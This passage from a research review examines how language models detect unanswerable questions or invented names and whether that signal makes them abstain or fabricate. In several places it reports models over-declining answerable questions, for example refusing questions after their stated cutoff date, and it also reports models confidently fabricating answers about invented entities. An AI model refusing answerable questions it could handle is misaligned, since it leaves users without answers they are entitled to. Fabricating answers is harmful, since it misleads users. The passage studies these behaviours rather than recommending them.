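Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components to Δ. It made the right choice for 81.4% of questions on average, 12.2 percentage points more than the rule of declining when Δ is negative. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0% on the same test questions.

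The policy also worked on two new benchmarks, HotpotQA and SelfAware, without further training. It beat the rule based on Δ for all twelve models the researchers tried, by an average of 6.9 points. Two of these were larger, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. For those two, the researchers had located the circuit and retrained the policy on the original benchmarks.

Some of the improvement may come from recognising types of question. The gain was about 22 points on KUQ but only 7 or 8 on the other two original benchmarks. The wording of a question about the future or an unsolved problem often shows that it has no settled answer. The researchers did not compare their policy with a classifier that saw only the question. They did test the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, which gave an accuracy of only 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered.

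Some of KUQ's labels are debatable too. One question asks whether "simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement" can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said yes, but KUQ labels the question unanswerable. The policy abstained, though many readers would probably prefer the original answer.

The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. ConfabQA's obscure questions all have known answers, so being able to spot unanswerable questions would not necessarily have helped Qwen3 with them.

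### Detecting an invented name without declining

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the signal it detected did not make the model decline to answer.

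The direction from one group's average activations to the other's also separated the groups perfectly. But when the researchers added this direction to the model's activations, the model declined fewer questions about invented names and fabricated more answers.

They compared this direction with one that promotes words used in refusals, such as "cannot". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine for these two directions was −0.06, so a push of 10 units along the detection direction moves the activations 0.6 units away from refusal. A second detection direction, based on the model's output vocabulary, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction and partly worked, lowering fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

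On a harder set of questions, turning this second direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better than not intervening. The model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of subtler ones, up from 13%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. However, the researchers had little basis for choosing 15 degrees, because they picked it from tests on 20 invented names in which most angles did about equally well.

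In the same Gemma model, however, Ferrando and colleagues found an unknown-name direction that did make the model decline, so the failure that Galeone and colleagues report may be specific to the directions they chose. Galeone and colleagues also found a similarly small cosine, 0.20, in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined every question about an invented name. The angle between the two directions therefore does not determine whether a model will fabricate.

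### A missing signal or an unused one

When a model guesses confidently, it may have no signal that it lacks the fact, or it may have a signal that does not affect its answer. A developer can use an existing signal by adjusting how the model chooses its answer, but a missing one would require further training or an outside source such as a search engine.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) developed a way to tell these cases apart. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical arguments, half of them with a false conclusion, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

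Most of this signal had reached the model's output. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe. It tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too. For example, if it were 6 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model would say "yes" to both, but a threshold of 5 would separate them. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

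The signal was almost absent in another task, where the model had to work out an ant's position after a long series of moves. The AUROC was 0.54 for the logits and 0.58 for the probe, so a better threshold would not have helped. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write ordinary answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. In such cases, a probe's success does not show that the model has hidden knowledge.

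The evidence that models fail to use a signal they have is therefore strongest for invented names, invalid arguments and questions with no answer, where a model can detect some property of the input. The evidence is mixed for obscure but real facts. Qwen3's activations added little to what the question revealed about whether the model had learned the fact, whereas Llama's added much more. A missing or very weak signal better explains Qwen3's errors on ConfabQA, but this applies only to the activations before the answer begins. Kazei notes that a clearer signal might appear while the model is writing.

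Both problems can also occur in the same model. The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect refusals, but they respond to the name and carry little information about the particular fact. Training could also leave a useful signal with no effect on the model's answers, because scoring that rewards guessing gives developers little reason to make a model act on its uncertainty.

### How far the results carry to larger models

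ConfabQA's main results come from three models with at most about 3 billion parameters, and Kazei acknowledges that nobody has repeated the study on models with 7 billion or more. The two Qwen3 models have similar margins, which suggests that a modest increase in size changes little without a change in training, but this is not evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the larger model in each of the five families separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, as measured by the AUROC of Δ. The larger model also answered a smaller share of the unanswerable questions in four families, but in the Ministral family the share rose from 24% to 36%.

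On the logic task, the probe's advantage over the model's own logits fell from 0.076 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. If this trend holds elsewhere, a probe may find less hidden information in larger models because more of it reaches the output. Larger models can still fail to use that information, though. Qwen3-8B was less accurate than Qwen3-4B when it could answer freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

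Steering may not carry over as easily. Galeone and colleagues found nearly the same angle between detection and refusal in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but the intervention that worked on the smaller version had little effect on the larger one.

Some evidence points to date-based refusals in a much larger model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowledge of any later event. The paper warns that a model's training data can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so a model that follows the stated date may decline questions it could answer. Recent large models also decline questions for reasons other than dates. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined most of the obscure questions in SimpleQA.

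Leading models also appear to have some information about their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that they could predict their own behaviour better than an outside observer could, though the ability did not transfer easily between models or tasks. But a model can predict its answer without knowing whether it is right. For example, it could correctly predict that it will name Adenauer even if that answer is wrong.

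A researcher could repeat Kazei's basic test on a current commercial model, without access to its activations, by asking about obscure older facts and recent events and counting the refusals and wrong answers in each group. Asking the same questions with the years removed or changed would show whether the date itself was causing the refusals.
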